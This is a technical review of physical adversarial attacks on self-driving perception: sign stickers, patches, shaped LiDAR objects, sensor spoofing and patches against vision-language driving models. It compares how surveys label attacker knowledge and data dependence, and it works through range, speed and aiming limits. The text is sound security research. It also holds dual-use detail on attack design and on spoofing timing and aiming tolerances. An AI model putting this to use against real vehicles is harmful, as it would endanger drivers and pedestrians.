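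The 2018 paper also describes stickers that make the detector report a stop sign where there is none. According to Modas and colleagues, who call the stickers data-agnostic in the text of their survey, they worked between 25% and 79% of the time on a clean wall. Eykholt and colleagues describe the results as preliminary, and tests on one kind of background are little evidence that the stickers would work in "any scene".

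The survey also covers *ShapeShifter* (2018), a white-box, class-universal attack by Chen and colleagues on Faster R-CNN. Indoors, the detector identified the altered stop signs as the attacker's chosen wrong object 87% of the time and as any wrong object 93% of the time. When a car drove towards the signs, the detector usually missed them. The attack was designed to cause misclassification, but its main effect on the road was to hide the signs, so the goal column should record the effect observed in testing.

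### Patches for people and for whole scenes

Thys, van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) made a patch that hides the person carrying it from a detector. Modas and colleagues explain that the loss combines how printable the colours are, how smoothly they blend and the detector's highest score for the presence of an object. On images where the detector had found every person, the patch reduced its recall (the share of people it found) to 26.4%. *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023) reports that printed copies hid people from YOLO.

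The survey labels the attack white-box and class-universal, and the class it covers is far more varied than stop signs. However, the attack targeted a surveillance camera, and the survey's table records no test in a driving setting.

In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) dropped the requirement that a perturbation be faint. They computed a conspicuous patch that affects a classifier's output more than anything else in view. In their best-known example, a sticker on a table led the classifier to label the whole photograph "toaster" with 99% confidence. They describe their patches as universal, targeted and robust, where "robust" means that the patches still work when the view changes.

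Other researchers classify the patch the same way. *Redesigning Traffic Signs to Mitigate Machine-Learning Patch Attacks* (2024) calls it input-agnostic, unlike attacks that compute a new square for every image. *PatchCleanser* (2021) lists it as white-box and mentions a later method that designs patches without access to the model's internals. The survey gives a success rate of about 89% for a patch covering a tenth of the image, but that figure comes from pasting the patch into stored images.

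A car's perception system has to detect many objects at once, so a classifier that gives one answer for a whole image represents it poorly. Lee and Kolter (2019) designed a patch to attack object detectors that can sit anywhere in view without touching the objects it hides. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022) describes how the patch is computed. Each step draws a new image from a dataset, applies a random rotation, scale, position and brightness, and changes the patch to increase the detector's loss. This averages over both scenes and views, so the data-agnostic label suits the design.

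Modas and colleagues report that a randomly placed patch lowered the detector's mean average precision from 40.9% to 7.2%. This measure combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are correct, averaged over the classes. It can fall because real objects disappear or because false ones appear, so the drop doesn't show how often the patch hid objects. The survey also reports that the patch hid most objects but had a weaker effect on those farther away.

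*Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* reports that an earlier patch by Liu and colleagues reduced YOLO's score from 65.70% to 0.02%. The starting scores differ, so the tests were not the same, and this much stronger result does not establish that the patch is more powerful. Neither figure can be used to predict how many pedestrians a car would miss.

### Two methods in one LiDAR paper

LiDAR measures shape and is largely unaffected by printed colour, so a sticker is of little use against it. In *Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems*, Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019) instead altered the shape of an object. This paper is separate from the one on laser-injected points, though both target Apollo and they have two authors in common. With a physical object, the attacker can't place points freely, because every point must lie where a laser beam meets the object's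 surface.

Cao and colleagues' white-box method uses gradients to move the corners of a digital mesh. Apollo counts how many points fall in each cell of a grid. Moving a point slightly usually leaves it in the same cell, so the count doesn't change and the gradient is zero. The method replaces this count with a soft count that shares each point among neighbouring cells. In one dimension, a point 30% of the way from one cell's centre to the next would add 0.7 to the first and 0.3 to the second. Moving it to 40% would change the shares to 0.6 and 0.4, so the attacker gets a nonzero gradient.

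But Apollo itself uses whole counts, so an object that fools the smooth approximation may fail against the real software. The researchers had to sharpen the approximation to reduce this gap. Even an attacker with full knowledge can therefore face a small transfer problem between the approximation and the software in the car.

The paper's black-box method needs no gradients. It makes many random changes to the mesh, keeps the shapes that best evade the detector, and repeats. According to the survey, the white-box objects went undetected 71% of the time, while the black-box ones had low success rates when placed in the environment.

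The survey calls the white-box method data-agnostic and the black-box method data-specific. It doesn't explain why, even though both methods produce a single shape to leave on the road. Cao and colleagues computed their objects using a recorded road scene, then printed some and drove a LiDAR-equipped car past them. This is good evidence that a shape still works when the car's position relative to it changes, but it doesn't show that the shape works in every scene.

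No single label would be accurate for the whole paper. "White-box, 71%" leaves out the weaker method, and "black-box, tested on a real car" suggests that an attacker without inside knowledge could match the white-box result. *Navigating Threats* describes another LiDAR attack with both white-box and black-box versions, using printed objects at the roadside. Each method needs its own label, and a method tested on several models needs one for each model.

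| Method and target | Data dependence | Knowledge of the model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered traffic signs, first network (Sitawarin and colleagues) | Data-specific (one sign) | White-box | 54.3% of stored images |
| Altered traffic signs, second network (Sitawarin and colleagues) | Data-specific (one sign) | Grey-box, shared training data | 7.1% of stored images |
| Abstract stickers, first classifier (Eykholt and colleagues) | Class-universal (stop signs) | White-box | 84.8% of frames from a moving car |
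| Poster, YOLO v2 (Eykholt and colleagues) | Class-universal (stop signs) | White-box | 72.5% of outdoor frames |
| Poster, Faster R-CNN (Eykholt and colleagues) | Class-universal (stop signs) | Black-box, if the models' training data differed | 40.2% of outdoor frames |
| Person-hiding patch (Thys and colleagues) | Class-universal (people) | White-box | Recall cut to 26.4% |
| Scene-wide patch (Lee and Kolter) | Data-agnostic | White-box | Mean average precision cut from 40.9% to 7.2% |
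| Shaped object, gradients (Cao and colleagues) | Data-agnostic in the survey, on limited evidence | White-box | Undetected 71% of the time |
| Shaped object, random search (Cao and colleagues) | Data-specific | Black-box, with queries | Low |

### Academic attacks on commercial cars

Researchers had tried patches and posters on commercial products before 2025, usually one product at a time. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) extended the method of *DARTS* and reports consistent success against one car's sign recognition without inside knowledge. *bAdvertisement* (2022) used no gradients. It changed a number in a lottery advertisement so that a Mobileye 630 PRO, a driver-assistance camera, would take it for a speed limit. The attacker needs some knowledge of the system, because they have to know which speed limits it recognises, but they can learn this by testing it.

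Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2025, tested four recent cars from different popular brands. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised a 25 mph limit, with one car doing both. The researchers chose the three published sign-hiding attacks that had worked on unfamiliar models in the physical world:

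- the sticker version of RP2 for detectors;
- SIB, from *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018);
- FTE, a 2022 attack that had reportedly worked on an unnamed commercial car.

RP2, FTE and SIB had no public code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt them with advice from the original researchers. The rebuilt RP2 and FTE came close to their published success rates, and the rebuilt SIB did better than the original. The team computed each attack on two surrogate models, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN. Combining the three attacks, two surrogates and five pairings of car and sign gave 30 combinations, and the team drove each one three times.

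Two of the 30 combinations succeeded in every run, both against the stop-sign function of the same car, and the other 28 failed in every run. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% reported in the original papers for transfer to other academic models. The published rates were also poor predictors of which attacks would work. FTE had the highest rate, 89.8%, but failed on all four cars, while RP2 had the lowest, 18.9%, and was one of the two that succeeded.

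With only three runs per combination, an attack that works half the time would fail every run in one case out of eight, so some of the 28 failed combinations may work some of the time. Still, the failures are too many and too consistent for chance alone to explain. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate is generous, because it counts all the sales of five brands based on one model from each of four.

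Three of the four cars also differed from academic detectors by keeping a detected sign in memory until they had passed it, which Wang and colleagues call spatial memorisation. The researchers showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. The three cars still treated the sign as present, even though ordinary object tracking drops an object within about three seconds.

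It makes hiding a sign much harder and adding a false one easier. Suppose that the system has ten separate chances to detect a sign, and that an attack hides it each time with probability 0.9. If the chances are independent, the sign stays hidden throughout with probability

$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35.$$

An attack that adds a false sign needs to succeed only once. If it has a 0.1 probability of succeeding in each of ten video frames, the probability that it succeeds at least once is $1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$. This assumes the frames are independent, but successive frames look alike, so the true probability would be lower. When Wang and colleagues accounted for memorisation, the success rates of some hiding attacks fell from a published range of roughly 50% to 90% to 6.6% or less, even in white-box tests.

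Memorisation can't fully explain why attacks failed. The one car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign function, and the car on which two attacks succeeded had it. Differences between the cars' models and the surrogate models probably matter at least as much. The researchers say only that memorisation may be one major factor.

### Attacks on driving models since 2025

Newer research targets end-to-end systems and vision-language models, which combine camera images with text and can explain their driving decisions in words. *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) argues that older physical attacks don't carry over easily because they target low-level perception. It proposes a camouflage pattern and reports that it caused wrong driving commands across several models and scenarios, with a 30% improvement over earlier attacks on its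 own measures. The 30% figure compares attacks and doesn't show how often the camouflage works. "Universal" here covers both scenarios and models, which need separate entries in the classification.

*Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) optimised patches for several vision-language driving systems in CARLA, a driving simulator. It used natural evolution strategies, a method that estimates the gradient from the loss at many random variations of the patch:

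$$\nabla_v L \approx \frac{1}{nh}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(v + h u_i)\, u_i.$$

Each $u_i$ is a random direction, $h$ is the step size, and $n$ is the number of variations. The sum gives more weight to directions that increase the loss. The loss is based on semantic similarity, which measures how close two texts are in meaning. This could give the attacker graded feedback even from a model that outputs no confidence scores, because "slow down slightly" is closer to "stop" than "accelerate" is.

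The knowledge entry should be "black-box, with queries in a simulator". The paper calls its attacks "architecture-agnostic and deployment-realistic". "Architecture-agnostic" means that the method needs no knowledge of the architecture, not that one patch works on every architecture. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) examines that separate question. "Deployment-realistic" fits an attacker who has their own copy of the system, which is easy to obtain because the systems are open-source, but not one who can only query cars from the roadside. A data-agnostic label would require one unchanged patch to work on routes not used in the search.

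*AD²* assumes a more restricted attacker, who can't query the target but may use surrogates or ready-made manipulations. Someone who leaves a patch by the road is in the same position, though the attacks the paper describes include inserting ghost objects into images and electromagnetic interference, neither of which is a printed pattern. *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) likewise divides black-box attacks on driving systems into query-based and transfer-based ones, and treats grey-box attacks as a separate category. Both papers describe access more precisely than the 2020 labels do, and anyone classifying new work can adopt their terms directly.

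Wang and colleagues tested products with unknown software, so their results are stronger evidence about the threat to cars now on the road than simulator results could be.

### A worked classification

For example, one of the two successful combinations in those tests used RP2 stickers, computed on Faster R-CNN, to hide a stop sign from a commercial car.

1. **Target.** The attack has to defeat the car's whole sign-recognition function, from the camera to the dashboard display. The stickers change the scene and require no access to the car's computers, so the attack is physical. Its means is a patch and its goal is to hide an object.
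2. **Knowledge.** The computation used gradients, but they came from a public Faster R-CNN model trained on a public dataset. The researchers didn't know the carmaker's architecture or parameters and didn't query the car while computing the pattern. The label is black-box, by transfer only. They needed no facts about the rest of the vehicle or the camera hardware.
3. **Selection.** The researchers tried six patterns on this car's stop-sign function, and two worked. Without queries to find out which, an attacker choosing at random from the six would have a one-in-three chance of picking one that works.
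4. **Data dependence.** RP2 averages over images of stop signs, so its design is class-universal. The trials took place at a single site and don't establish that the stickers would work on other stop signs. The failures with speed-limit signs don't count against the label, because those signs belong to another class and had their own patterns.
5. **Conditions.** The tests took place outdoors in bright sun, with the car moving slowly. The unit is one approach to the sign, and an approach counts as a success if the car fails to display the sign before passing it.

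| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Means and goal | Patch; hides a stop sign |
| Knowledge of the model | Black-box, transfer from Faster R-CNN |
| Knowledge of the vehicle and hardware | None needed |
| Data dependence | Class-universal (stop signs), not tested across many signs |
| Result | 3 of 3 approaches, for one of two successful patterns among six |
| Test | Physical, outdoors, moving commercial car |

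The same attack needs a separate entry for the other car that recognises stop signs. That entry would have identical labels and a result of 0 of 3.

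## How the labels fall across sensor types, and how far surveys agree

The attack in that worked classification is black-box and class-universal. No row in the 2020 table by Modas and colleagues has both labels. The table covers 16 works in 19 rows, because one work attacks three kinds of sensor and another attacks two. Ten rows list device attacks, and nine list attacks that use objects or patches.

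| Sensor and means | Rows | White-box | Grey-box | Black-box | Data-agnostic | Data-specific or class-universal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultrasonic, device | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Radar, device | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Satellite navigation, device | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| LiDAR, device | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Camera, device | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| LiDAR, object | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
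| Camera, object or patch | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 19 | 13 | 3 | 4 | 12 | 8 |

The labels on each axis add up to 20 because the paper on LiDAR objects has two methods with different labels. The survey's text labels four of the six camera attacks in the last column class-universal and one data-specific. It gives no such label to the sixth, the printed objects of Athalye and colleagues, who computed a separate pattern for each object.

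Device attacks are nearly all data-agnostic, and their knowledge labels are spread almost evenly, with four white-box, three grey-box and three black-box. All nine object and patch rows include a white-box method, but only three include a data-agnostic one. Six of the nine cover attacks meant to make the system misclassify something, while no device row does.

Six of the seven grey- and black-box entries are data-agnostic, compared with six of the 13 white-box ones. These counts don't show that attackers who know less produce attacks that work more widely, because all six of those grey- and black-box entries are device attacks, which are usually data-agnostic whatever the attacker knows. The only black-box entry among the objects and patches is data-specific.

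Three of the nine combinations are empty: grey-box with each of the two narrower data labels, and black-box with class-universal. The RP2 stickers from the worked classification now belong in the black-box, class-universal combination, at least by design.

The counts are small enough that a few labelling decisions could change them. Three of the four black-box entries come from two papers that share authors, the 2016 study by Yan, Xu and Liu and the 2018 study by Xu, Yan and colleagues. Radar has only one row, and Modas and colleagues call that attack both black-box and grey-box, so its label depends on which of their sentences one follows.

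The data-dependence pattern is more robust. The survey's text describes GPS attacks in general and a patch that adds false stop signs as data-agnostic, but its table does not mark the GPS replay attack or the stop-sign paper that way. Following the text would raise the data-agnostic count from nine to all ten device rows, and from three to four of the nine other rows. Counting the optimised LiDAR points as data-specific, as their tests suggest, would lower the device count by one. Most device rows are data-agnostic on any of these readings.

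### Five surveys, five samples

Four later surveys, three of them already mentioned, classify attacks on the same kinds of sensor. The fourth, *Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems in the Physical World* (Chi, Msahli and colleagues, 2024), is meant to cover attacks that succeeded physically, although some of its examples ran only in a simulator.

| Survey | Works classified | Treatment of attacker knowledge | Nearest equivalent to data dependence |
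|---|---|---|---|
| Modas and colleagues | 16 | White-, grey- or black-box | An axis of its own |
| Chi and colleagues | 51, from 2020 to 2024 | All counted as black-box | None |
| Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues | 21, from a search covering 2017 to January 2024 | Separate labels for model and system | Whether the attack suits one kind of target or many |
| Zhang and colleagues | 121, from 2015 to 2025 | White-, grey- or black-box, given for groups of similar attacks | Whether the attack works outside the original test environment |
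| Khan, Islam and Hasan | 48, from 2019 to 2025 | White-, grey- or black-box | None |

Khan, Islam and Hasan sampled 17 studies of cameras, 17 of LiDAR, seven of radar and seven of sensor fusion. They found that black-box attacks are largely confined to cameras, but the 2020 table shows almost the reverse. In the table, all eight camera attacks that use objects or patches are white-box, the only black-box camera attack shines light into the lens, and half the black-box entries concern ultrasonic sensors.

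Part of the difference comes from the samples. Khan, Islam and Hasan excluded anything published before 2019, and their sample has no group for ultrasonic sensors. Their four examples of black-box attacks all target cameras, and two of these, both on lane detection, date from 2021, too late for the earlier survey to include.

The definitions also differ. Khan, Islam and Hasan count an attack as black-box if it relies on transferability, which includes a pattern computed on a public model and used against an unknown one. Modas and colleagues usually label an attack by the model it was computed on, as they did with the stop-sign poster. The definition probably matters most for printed patterns, which are easy to compute on one model and try on another. Only relabelling the same papers under both definitions would show how much of the difference in labels is due to the definitions.

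Two of the surveys disagree less about radar than their summaries suggest. Zhang and colleagues cite four white-box and two black-box works on radar spoofing, labelling them by whether the attacker already knows the radar's waveform or has to estimate it from observed transmissions. Khan, Islam and Hasan conclude that radar attacks rely on white-box assumptions, but at least three of the seven radar studies in their table have a different label. Both surveys therefore include black-box or grey-box radar attacks, and white-box attacks don't make up much more than half of the radar work in either.

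About five of the 17 LiDAR studies in that table are also not white-box. Most of the LiDAR and radar exceptions put something physical in the scene, such as an object wrapped in metal foil, instead of transmitting a signal. The contrast Khan, Islam and Hasan draw between sensors therefore partly reflects a difference in means of attack, as it did in 2020.

Chi and colleagues use the broadest definition of "black-box". They reason that carmakers keep their networks secret but that an attacker can use an open-source surrogate. So they use the term to describe a real attacker's situation, even if the researchers computed the attack with white-box gradients. They report covering 51 physical black-box attacks, compared with between 5 and 16 in each of six earlier surveys. Newer publications explain some of that gap, but counting transfer attacks as black-box also raises the total.

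### What happened to data dependence

The later surveys keep attacker knowledge in some form but mostly drop data dependence. Khan, Islam and Hasan classify attacks by seven properties and Chi and colleagues by four, and neither list includes the range of inputs on which a perturbation works. Chi and colleagues mention it in passing when they describe researchers who trained a patch on every fully visible vehicle in a video to make it more universal.

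Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues call an attack "specific" if it targets only one kind of object, such as traffic signs, and "generic" if it suits a wider range, such as any object at the roadside. Their distinction concerns the kind of target, not the range of inputs, so it does not replace the 2020 categories of data dependence. For example, a pattern that works unchanged on every stop sign is specific by their definition but class-universal by the 2020 one. A method that can disguise any roadside object is generic, but it is also data-specific if it needs a new pattern for each object.

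The same category records whether the attacker wants a particular wrong output, such as a speed limit of 90 instead of 60. Anyone converting these labels into the 2020 scheme has to check the original paper.

Zhang and colleagues come closer to assessing data dependence when they compare their survey with earlier ones, because they check whether each considers if an attack works outside the environment of the original study. An attack that works on one street but fails on the next would do badly on this measure and would also have narrow data dependence. But a laser attack can fail in a new place because its equipment can't cope with stronger sunlight, which has little to do with the range of inputs the attack was designed for.

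The surveys do not explain why they leave out data dependence, possibly because they focus more on consequences for the vehicle. A label for attacks on a single image may have seemed unnecessary, since an attack on a moving car has to work over many frames anyway. It is still useful to distinguish an attack that works on one stop sign from one that works on all stop signs, because the first has to be prepared again for every junction.

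### How often trained readers disagree

Two people who read the same paper may label it differently. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues measured this while building their taxonomy. At least two assessors classified each paper independently, entering their answers in a spreadsheet of 228 cells, and then settled their differences over 12 weekly meetings. They had major disagreements, about which category to choose, in around 20 cells (9%) and minor ones, about how to word a category, in about 80 more (35%). Twelve categories for 21 papers would make 252 cells, so these figures may date from before the sample was final.

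The assessors initially disagreed most about attacker knowledge, followed by the specificity category just described. These two categories are the closest to the two axes of the 2020 scheme, so the 9% average probably understates how often readers would at first disagree about those labels. The assessors had trouble agreeing on what the categories meant, and some papers did not state the information the assessors needed.

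Percentages of agreement also look better than they should when one label is very common. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two readers agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. Suppose that each reader labels 17 of 21 papers white-box and 4 black-box, roughly the proportions in this survey. Readers who assigned those labels at random would agree on

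$$p_e = \left(\tfrac{17}{21}\right)^2 + \left(\tfrac{4}{21}\right)^2 \approx 0.69$$

of the papers. If they actually agreed on 17 of the 21, or 81%, kappa would be only about 0.38. These numbers are invented, and Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues report percentages only, so nobody can tell from the published figures how far their agreement exceeded chance.

The meetings reduced disagreement and gave the assessors clearer definitions. But their final agreement partly reflects rules they worked out together, and a newcomer using the published definitions might not reach the same level of agreement. Zhang and colleagues took a similar precaution. Two experts independently drew a diagram of how each attack's errors spread through the vehicle, then compared their diagrams and agreed on one version.

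Papers can also be mislabeled after the labels are settled. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues list four papers as using black-box knowledge of the model, but they also list all four as assuming white-box knowledge. They give some papers both labels because those papers contain several attacks, which may explain part of the overlap. Khan, Islam and Hasan discuss a study that uses objects such as grass, poles and ladders to mislead depth estimation. They cite it as an example of a white-box attack, but their table appears to give it a different label.

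Their summary figures also need checking. They state that about 75% of the 48 studies propose no defence or only a narrow one, and that 16 propose defences designed for several sensors. That leaves 32 studies in the first group, which is 67%, not 75%.

### The same attacks in several surveys

Jing and colleagues painted three white dots on a road and got a Tesla Model S to follow them as if they were a lane marking. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues classify the attacker's knowledge of the model as black-box, as do Khan, Islam and Hasan. Chi and colleagues describe the attack as query-based, which is consistent with the black-box label.

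The surveys disagree on how to classify the patches by Sato and colleagues that imitate dirt on the road. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues list the attack as white-box and do not include it among their four black-box papers. Khan, Islam and Hasan cite a lane-detection attack by Sato and colleagues as black-box, and Chi and colleagues call the dirt patches transfer-based. The attack targeted openpilot's lane-centring network, so it should be labelled white-box if the researchers used that network both to compute the gradients and to test the patches. A test on a system whose internals they did not know would be black-box, but only through transfer.

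Another case is a 3D-printed traffic cone that Cao and colleagues shaped so that neither a camera nor a LiDAR would detect it. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues classify the attack as white-box at the model level. Chi and colleagues report that it used the gradient of an open-source fusion system, but they include it in their survey of black-box attacks. The two surveys agree about what the researchers did and differ only in how they use the term "black-box".

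Tu and colleagues placed an object on a car's roof to hide the car from LiDAR. According to Chi and colleagues, they designed the object with a genetic algorithm, which improves a shape by repeated variation and selection and needs no gradients. Khan, Islam and Hasan include two studies by Tu and colleagues in their sample and classify both as grey-box. But a genetic algorithm can work from the model's outputs alone, so the method that Chi and colleagues describe fits the black-box label. It would be grey-box if the attacker also knew something more, such as the network's architecture.

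Four attacks are too few to estimate how often surveys conflict, but they suggest that when surveys disagree, the attack paper's description of its computation is better evidence than a majority of the labels. Two surveys that use the same broad definition will agree for that reason alone.

### Why the counts do not rank the sensors

Khan, Islam and Hasan take the concentration of black-box work on cameras as a sign that visual attacks are more practical. That is plausible, since a printed sticker costs less than a laser aimed at a moving car. But cameras are also easier to study, because a researcher can download road images and a trained detector instead of buying a sensor. There would therefore be many camera papers even if cameras were no easier to attack on the road.

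Chi and colleagues looked specifically for successful attacks, so their counts don't show how often attacks on each sensor type fail. If 100 teams attacked cameras and 20 succeeded, while 10 teams attacked radar and 5 succeeded, a survey of successful attacks would contain four times as many camera attacks, even though the radar teams' success rate was more than twice as high.

Small differences in how surveys select studies also affect their counts. Chi and colleagues found only one attack that used radio waves to create false radar signals, while Khan, Islam and Hasan list five studies of radar signal attacks from a slightly longer period. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues excluded attacks that only make a sensor malfunction, which removes much of the device work in the 2020 table. A low count in any of these surveys may therefore mean that researchers rarely tried the attack, that they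 tried it and failed, or that the reviewers left it out.

The counts are good evidence of what researchers chose to test and publish. Comparing how vulnerable the sensors are would require giving attackers the same budget and access for each sensor and reporting every attempt. The trials of sign-hiding attacks on commercial cars came closer to this standard for one function of one sensor, because the researchers reported the 28 combinations that failed as well as the two that worked.

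## What the labels leave out: range, speed and precision

An attack's labels don't show whether it would reach a car on the road, and neither does the number of published attacks. Modas and colleagues acknowledge that device attacks also depend on vehicle speed, range and device precision, but their table records none of these. Its closest column marks tests relevant to autonomous vehicles, and it gives the same tick to a test with a car reversing into a parking space as to one with a car approaching a stop sign at 32 km/h.

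A device that works on a bench can fail on the road because its signal is too weak at a distance, the car leaves its beam too soon, or the attacker can't aim it accurately enough. A stronger transmitter would solve only the first problem, so range, speed and precision need separate entries.

### Distances that measure different things

The text of the survey gives distances for many attacks, but they don't all measure the same thing.

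| Attack | Distance in the survey | What the distance measures |
|---|---|---|
| Blinding a camera with light | 0.5 to 2 m | From the light to the camera |
| Patch that adds a false stop sign | 3 m | From the patch to the camera |
| Jamming or spoofing ultrasonic sensors | Up to 10 m | From the device to a reversing car |
| LiDAR relay | 20 to 50 m | From the LiDAR to the false object |
| Stop sign hidden from a detector | 9.1 m | From the sign to where the recording starts |
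| Stop sign altered by *ShapeShifter* | 60.9 m | From the sign to where the drive starts |
| Stop sign altered to mislead classifiers | 76 m | From the sign to where the drive starts |

The LiDAR figure is the easiest to misread. A relay attacker can add a delay, so a device right next to the sensor can place a false object far away. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) compares earlier LiDAR attacks and lists this one with a maximum range of 1 metre. Mistaking the false object's distance of 20 to 50 metres for the attacker's range would overestimate that range at least twentyfold. Satellite navigation figures can be misread in the same way. A replay attack shifted the computed position by hundreds of kilometres in simulations, but that figure doesn't indicate how far the transmitter can be from the car.

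The distances for the sign tests are how far the car was from the altered sign when it started. A car that starts 76 metres away also passes through every shorter distance, and the attack may work over only part of the approach.

The factor that limits an attack's range depends on the sensor. Light from an ordinary lamp spreads out, so its intensity falls with the square of the distance. A camera 2 metres away receives a sixteenth of the light it would receive at 0.5 metres, and one 50 metres away receives a ten-thousandth. A laser beam spreads much less, so aiming becomes the harder problem.

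For sensors that emit their own signal, distance weakens the genuine echo as well. A radar wave spreads on the way to an object and again on the way back, so the strength of the echo from a small object falls with the fourth power of the distance. A jammer's signal travels only one way, so its strength falls with the square. If the object and the jammer both move from 10 to 20 metres away, the echo becomes 16 times weaker but the jamming only 4 times weaker. A short attack range in a radar test may therefore reflect the equipment or the test site more than any physical limit.

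An attacker who has to detect a LiDAR's pulses before responding has more difficulty at long range, because the pulses fan out from the sensor. If a LiDAR fires once every 0.2 degrees, neighbouring pulses are 3.5 cm apart at 10 metres and 35 cm apart at 100 metres. At the longer distance, a small receiver will often be in a gap between pulses and detect nothing.

With printed patterns, the limit is image resolution. An object of width $w$ at distance $d$ covers about

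$$n = \frac{N}{2\tan(\theta/2)} \cdot \frac{w}{d}$$

pixels, where $N$ is the width of the image in pixels and $\theta$ is the camera's field of view. Suppose the image is 1,920 pixels wide and the field of view is 60 degrees. A stop sign 75 cm wide then covers about 137 pixels at 9.1 metres but only 16 at 76 metres. A 10 cm sticker on it shrinks from 18 pixels to 2. At the longer distance, most of the printed detail has disappeared, although the system may also struggle to read a clean sign.

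The effect of distance also depends on the attacker's goal. According to Modas and colleagues, distance was the main difficulty for *ShapeShifter* when the attacker would accept any wrong answer, while viewing angle mattered most when the attacker wanted a specific wrong answer.

### How long a car stays within reach

Camera blinding worked from 0.5 to 2 metres, which is a window of 1.5 metres. A car crosses it in the time

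$$t = \frac{1.5\ \text{m}}{v},$$

where $v$ is the speed of the car relative to the light. At 5 km/h this takes about 1.1 seconds, and at 50 km/h about 0.11 seconds. A camera running at 30 frames a second records about 32 frames in the first case and three in the second. A LiDAR that scans ten times a second completes about 11 scans in the first case and one in the second.

The effect may last longer than the car's time in the window. Modas and colleagues report that a laser blinded a camera completely for about 3 seconds, and that exposure control typically takes 1 to 6 seconds to settle. A car at 50 km/h travels 42 metres in 3 seconds. If a tenth of a second of light were enough to cause the full effect, the short window would hinder an attacker much less. A test with a steady light and a stationary camera can't show whether so brief an exposure is enough, because the light can reach the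 lens for as long as the researchers like.

Whether an attack's range is sufficient depends on the attacker's speed relative to the victim's car, which in turn depends on where the attacker is. Modas and colleagues describe three positions for LiDAR attacks: another vehicle close to the victim, a device at the roadside, and a "mechanic" who has a short time to fix a device to the victim's car. A device on the car has no relative speed and stays within centimetres of the sensor, so a range of 2 metres is ample. The same device at the roadside would have only a tenth of a second to act while the car was in range. Readers therefore need to know the attacker's position to judge whether an attack with a 2-metre range is practical.

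An altered sign stays in place and needs no aiming, so speed mainly reduces the number of frames in which it has to work. The tests that began 76 metres away used speeds of up to 32 km/h, and *ShapeShifter* used 8 to 24 km/h. At 32 km/h, a car covers 76 metres in about 8.6 seconds and records about 257 frames. At 60 km/h, it would take 4.6 seconds and record 137 frames. That is still plenty, so it matters more whether the attack works in the part of the approach where the car has to decide to brake.

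Sato and colleagues take the braking distance at 60 km/h to be 20 metres, excluding reaction time. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so it is 9.1 metres at about 40 km/h. A car going any faster would have to start braking before the point where the 9.1-metre recordings began. Those recordings are good evidence that the attack can hide a nearby sign, but they can't show that a faster car would miss the sign until it was too late to stop.

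Modas and colleagues also state that the ultrasonic and radar attacks from 2016 work only against slowly moving vehicles, though they give no speed. This limit matters much less for ultrasonic sensors than for radar. Cars use ultrasonic sensors mainly for parking, so an attack that works only at low speed can still affect most of their use. Radar also tracks traffic on fast roads, which tests on slow vehicles don't cover.

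### Aiming, timing and fabrication

"Precision" can refer to how accurately an attacker points a device, how accurately they time its signal, or how accurately they make an object.

Aiming gets harder with distance because the target looks smaller. An opening of width $w$ at distance $d$ spans an angle of

$$\theta = 2\arctan\left(\frac{w}{2d}\right).$$

A sensor opening 5 cm wide spans 2.9 degrees at 1 metre, 0.29 degrees at 10 metres and 0.03 degrees at 100 metres. A person can probably hold a device steady enough to keep it aimed at the opening from 1 metre away, but not from 100 metres. Sato and colleagues point out that a 1-degree error moves the beam about 1.7 metres at 100 metres, enough to miss most of the car.

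The timing precision an attacker needs depends on the speed of the signal. An attacker who wants a false ultrasonic echo to appear within 1.5 metres of a chosen distance can mistime it by almost 9 thousandths of a second. For a false LiDAR point with the same tolerance, the error can be at most 10 billionths of a second, because light is nearly 900,000 times faster than sound.

The car's movement makes timing harder for an attacker travelling alongside it, but not for one at the roadside. For a false wall to stay in one place on the road while the car approaches at 60 km/h, the wall's distance from the LiDAR has to shrink by 1.7 metres per scan, at ten scans a second. A stationary roadside device can achieve this by answering each pulse after the same delay, because its own distance from the car shrinks by the same amount. A device in a vehicle travelling alongside the car would have to shorten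 its delay from scan to scan, or the wall would move forward with the car.

Fabrication errors can affect the printed colours, the shape of a solid object or the placement of a sticker. They occur before the car arrives, so an attacker can inspect the result and throw away a bad copy. Aiming and timing errors can recur in every frame, and the attacker may have no chance to correct them. A static test therefore predicts performance on the road better for a printed pattern than for a laser, provided the pattern is tested at the relevant distances and angles.

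A bench test doesn't reveal most of these difficulties. The sensor stays still and the researchers know where it is, so the device doesn't have to find or track it. They can align the device once by hand and take as long as they need. A 1-degree error moves the beam by less than 2 cm at 1 metre, so the beam may still hit the sensor's opening.

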